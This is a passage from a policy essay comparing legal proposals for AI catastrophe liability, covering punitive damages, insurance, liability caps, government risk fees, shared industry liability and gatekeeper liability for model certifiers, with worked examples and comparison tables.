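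Nuclear utilities also police one another. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections. Trout recounts that the institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by giving the company's board and its regulator warnings that the two executives had ignored.

Weil rejects the comparison because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can require it, but nobody knows how to do the same for AI systems of any capability. Weil therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, whereas a cap passes that risk to the public.

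Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability, so a cap set above a developer's assets is an improvement. Trout also thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful. That may be true, but doing less could be the right response to a model that might cause a $2 trillion harm. Under a $200 billion cap, a developer would have no financial reason to treat that harm as worse than a $200 billion one.

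Certifiers would be completely immune under this model, because only developers would be liable. The FRONTIER Act divides liability for catastrophes in a similar way, but doesn't require the insurance that makes the nuclear version work. Insurers might still hire certifiers to do inspections, and could drop the bad ones.

### A government that charges in advance

For risks too large for any private insurer, Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee each time they train a large model. The fee would depend on the likelihood and size of the disasters the model might cause. For a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss, the fee would be $1 million. If the potential loss were ten times larger and equally likely, the fee would be $10 million.

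The fee is in effect a tax on danger, which the developer pays whether or not anything goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on victims, courts or the developer's survival. It is the only proposal here that could charge developers in proportion to the harm of extinction without waiting for an accident. It couldn't compensate anyone afterwards, and Trout acknowledges that even governments can't pay for such a risk.

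The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To discourage lying, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the other experts will answer. The method gives the largest rewards for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts who expect most others to be honest do best by giving their real opinion.

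Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's own answers when setting its fee and surveying far more independent experts than developers. A more serious problem is that honest experts, even when rewarded for sincerity, may not know whether the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand or one in a million.

The fee could also fail to change developers' behaviour. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees for depending only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. But Trout would base the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Unless the fee also fell when a developer proved a particular model was safer, better testing would save the developer nothing. A discount for independent testing would fix that and give developers a reason to want certificates that the government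 believed.

Certifiers would pay nothing, but part of the revenue could help with their weakest point, the lack of good tests. Trout proposes spending it on safety research, with a matching rule that favours projects many developers support. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the rule would raise the total to $16 million, whereas a single gift of $4 million would not be matched.

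### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the rest of the industry pay any damages the responsible developer can't. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, and the formula might count its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American bank regulators use a similar formula to set what banks pay for deposit insurance.

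Suppose a developer causes a $500 billion harm but can pay only $100 billion, and four equally risky rivals split the remaining $400 billion. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, each rival expects to lose $100 million a year from someone else's carelessness. A $900 billion harm would double that loss. The larger the harm, the more reason the rivals have to press for safer practices, as long as they can pay.

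Companies might take more risks if their rivals had to help pay for the damage. Friedman answers that the public already bears the losses that a bankrupt company can't cover. Friedman thinks the cleanest safeguard is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has lost everything, but the article also considers making them pay earlier, in case keeping that company in business would help prevent later harm. If rivals pay only after a bankruptcy, the responsible company loses the same $100 billion in either disaster, so the rule doesn't give it a direct reason to worry more about the larger one. Any improvement has to come from rivals, who would need access to the company's secrets to know what to demand.

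Friedman expects developers to negotiate safety agreements, possibly with outside audits, and suggests an antitrust exemption to allow this. Any one developer would find it harder to corrupt a certifier that all of them had to trust. But as Friedman recognises, the scheme has no effect unless a court first holds a developer liable. A safe harbor would therefore prevent it from working.

Lawmakers could apply the same idea to certifiers. Ten certifiers with $50 million each could together pay $500 million, which is still only a tenth of a $5 billion harm, and a single false pass could bankrupt all ten.

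### Limiting what a certifier owes

Two law professors designed proposals specifically for gatekeepers. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Frank Partnoy proposed making gatekeepers strictly liable for a share of whatever the client had to pay. The two could negotiate the share, subject to a legal minimum. In *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform* (2004), John Coffee preferred strict liability capped at a multiple of the highest yearly revenue the gatekeeper had recently earned from that client.

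The table applies both ideas to a certifier that has $50 million and earns $2 million a year from a developer. It assumes a cap of ten times that revenue under Coffee's rule and a 5% share under Partnoy's.

| What the developer owes | Certifier pays under Coffee's cap | Certifier pays under Partnoy's share |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 million | $1 million |
| $200 million | $20 million | $10 million |
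| $1 billion | $20 million | $50 million |
| $5 billion | $20 million | $50 million |

Under Partnoy's rule, the certifier pays only a small part of each loss, so the penalty stays proportional to the harm up to $1 billion, compared with $50 million under full liability. But the small share also weakens the incentive to be careful. If lax work adds a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion harm, a certifier that pays 5% of the loss has an expected penalty of $50,000, which is too little to justify the $200,000 test.

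Coffee's cap makes the certifier more careful about ordinary harms but gives it no more reason to prevent a $5 billion harm than a $20 million one. The cap is also tied to the certifier's fee, which may be no higher for a dangerous model than for a harmless one. The cap's advantage is that the certifier can survive a large judgment. Courts have often refused to let victims sue certifiers because the damages might be ruinous, and a predictable limit would largely answer that concern.

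Both rules reach certifiers directly, which few other proposals do. Partnoy's rule would not work alongside a safe harbor that eliminated liability, because the certifier's 5% share would then be zero. A legislature could avoid this by basing the share on the victims' losses instead.

### Ending the safe harbor for large harms

Ball's optional threshold would restore some or all of a developer's liability once the harm exceeded an amount such as $500 million. If it restored all liability, a careless certified developer would owe nothing when misuse of its model caused $400 million in harm, but $600 million when it caused $600 million. That jump gives the developer an extra reason to contain a spreading harm before it reaches the threshold.

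The weaker version only presumes that the developer took reasonable care. If that presumption cut the chance of liability from 50% to 20%, the developer would expect to pay $120 million for a $600 million harm and $1.2 billion for a $6 billion harm. Its expected payment would be smaller, but still proportional to the harm.

Ball raises a serious worry about estimating the damage in advance. A shopkeeper who loses $50,000 in a cyberattack can't know whether the national total will pass $500 million. A legislature could ask an official to publish an early estimate and let claims proceed based on it, though developers would surely contest any figure close to $500 million.

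Van der Merwe and colleagues raise the broader concern that safe harbors could stop safety practices from improving while the field is still young. A company that is protected as long as it meets a standard has less reason to exceed it. A threshold would limit this problem to the smaller harms.

The threshold also conflicts with Weil's proposal. The $10 million accident that reveals a catastrophic risk would fall well inside the safe harbor, so victims couldn't sue and a court couldn't award damages for that risk. Lawmakers who wanted both would need an exception for near misses.

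Ball's threshold would again give developers a reason to prefer a certifier that finds catastrophic dangers. That preference would influence certifiers, though the threshold gives them no new liability.

### Extra damages for avoiding outside scrutiny

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could encourage independent checks by raising liability for developers that avoid them. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would pay extra damages if it hadn't hired competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable as well.

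Suppose a developer is liable for a $100 million harm. Under a full safe harbor, it would pay nothing with a certificate and $100 million without one. Under a rule that doubled damages for unchecked developers, it would pay $100 million with an independent check and $200 million without one. Both rules make the check worth $100 million to the developer. But under the second, the developer still pays for any harm the checkers miss, so it has a reason to hire good ones. A court could also decide after the harm that a lenient certifier was neither competent nor independent.

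Another of Ramakrishnan's options would penalise a developer if a precaution that a comparable developer was already using might have prevented its catastrophe. That would spread good practices without waiting for a regulator to require them. Another would add damages when a developer failed to discover or disclose a harm it had caused, which would partly address the worry about companies hiding near misses.

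None of this increases how much a developer can pay. Personal liability gives more to lose to managers who would otherwise lose little if the company failed, but a director with $20 million can lose no more from a $50 billion harm than from a $5 billion one. Ramakrishnan doubts that any set of liability reforms can fully overcome the incentive not to look for danger.

### Whether tort or regulation should lead

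Van der Merwe and colleagues argued in May 2024 that tort should fill gaps until proper regulation arrives and support it afterwards. A company can't pay more in damages than it has, judges are sometimes reluctant to impose enormous liability, and cases take years. They also describe a winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to release a model are those that most underestimate its dangers. Fear of lawsuits won't stop a company that sincerely believes its model is safe, but a rule that applies to every company might.

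In August of that year, Weil replied that liability should be the main policy tool because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. A tax suits carbon emissions because regulators can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide but can't trace a particular flood to it. Weil expects AI's risks to be hard to measure in advance and its harms to be easier to trace afterwards. This is also a reason to doubt Trout's fee.

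Weil adds that regulators know less than developers and will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Regulation is good at spreading known precautions, but strict liability also rewards a company for inventing new ones. Weil responds to the point about overconfident companies by saying that legislators could require insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself couldn't release the model.

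That answer brings the two sides closer than their papers' titles suggest, since an insurer that blocks a release by refusing coverage is doing a regulator's job. Weil also accepts a role for regulation in areas where liability can't work, such as election interference or protection against hacking by foreign states.

Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 article, has moved further towards regulation. In a newspaper piece that September, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared. The 2026 article says these capabilities are now emerging and that regulation before release is urgent, although it still defends negligence as the best liability rule.

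The 2026 article also describes how liability could make things worse. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may have years before the court's judgment. It has little left to lose, so it might gamble on an even riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. The punitive damages Weil proposes could put a developer in the same position after a fairly small accident, if the award exceeded its assets.

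Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about dangers nobody has looked for, because neither a jury nor an insurer can price them, while a regulator can order the search. But the article would let private experts do the checks, and it gives reasons to worry about those experts. Many work or have worked closely with the leading developers, some probably still own shares in those companies, and outside testers need the developers' permission to examine their models. Regulation through certifiers therefore still needs a way to keep them honest.

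The table compares the proposals on four conditions. The second column shows how far the penalty keeps growing with the harm.

| Proposal | How far the penalty grows | Could it price extinction? | Does anyone pay before the catastrophe? | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | Far beyond the payer's assets, unless courts limit the ratio | Yes, if a smaller accident comes first | Yes, after the smaller accident | Developers, and certifiers that victims can sue |
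| Compulsory insurance | Up to the policy limit | No | Yes, through premiums | Whoever must insure, and certifiers that insurers rely on |
| Minimum assets | Up to the payer's assets | No | No | Whoever must hold them |
| Nuclear model | Up to the cap | No | Yes, through premiums | Developers only; certifiers are immune |
| Government insurance | No fixed limit | Yes | Yes, through fees | Developers |
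| Shared residual liability | Up to the industry's combined assets, but only for rivals | No | No | Developers |
| Coffee's cap | Up to a multiple of the client's fees | No | No | Certifiers |
| Partnoy's share | Until the share exhausts the certifier's assets | No | No | Certifiers |
| Ball's threshold | Up to the developer's assets | No | No | Developers, and certifiers through them |
| Ramakrishnan's extra damages | Up to the developer's assets, plus those of its directors and officers | No | No | Developers, and certifiers through them |
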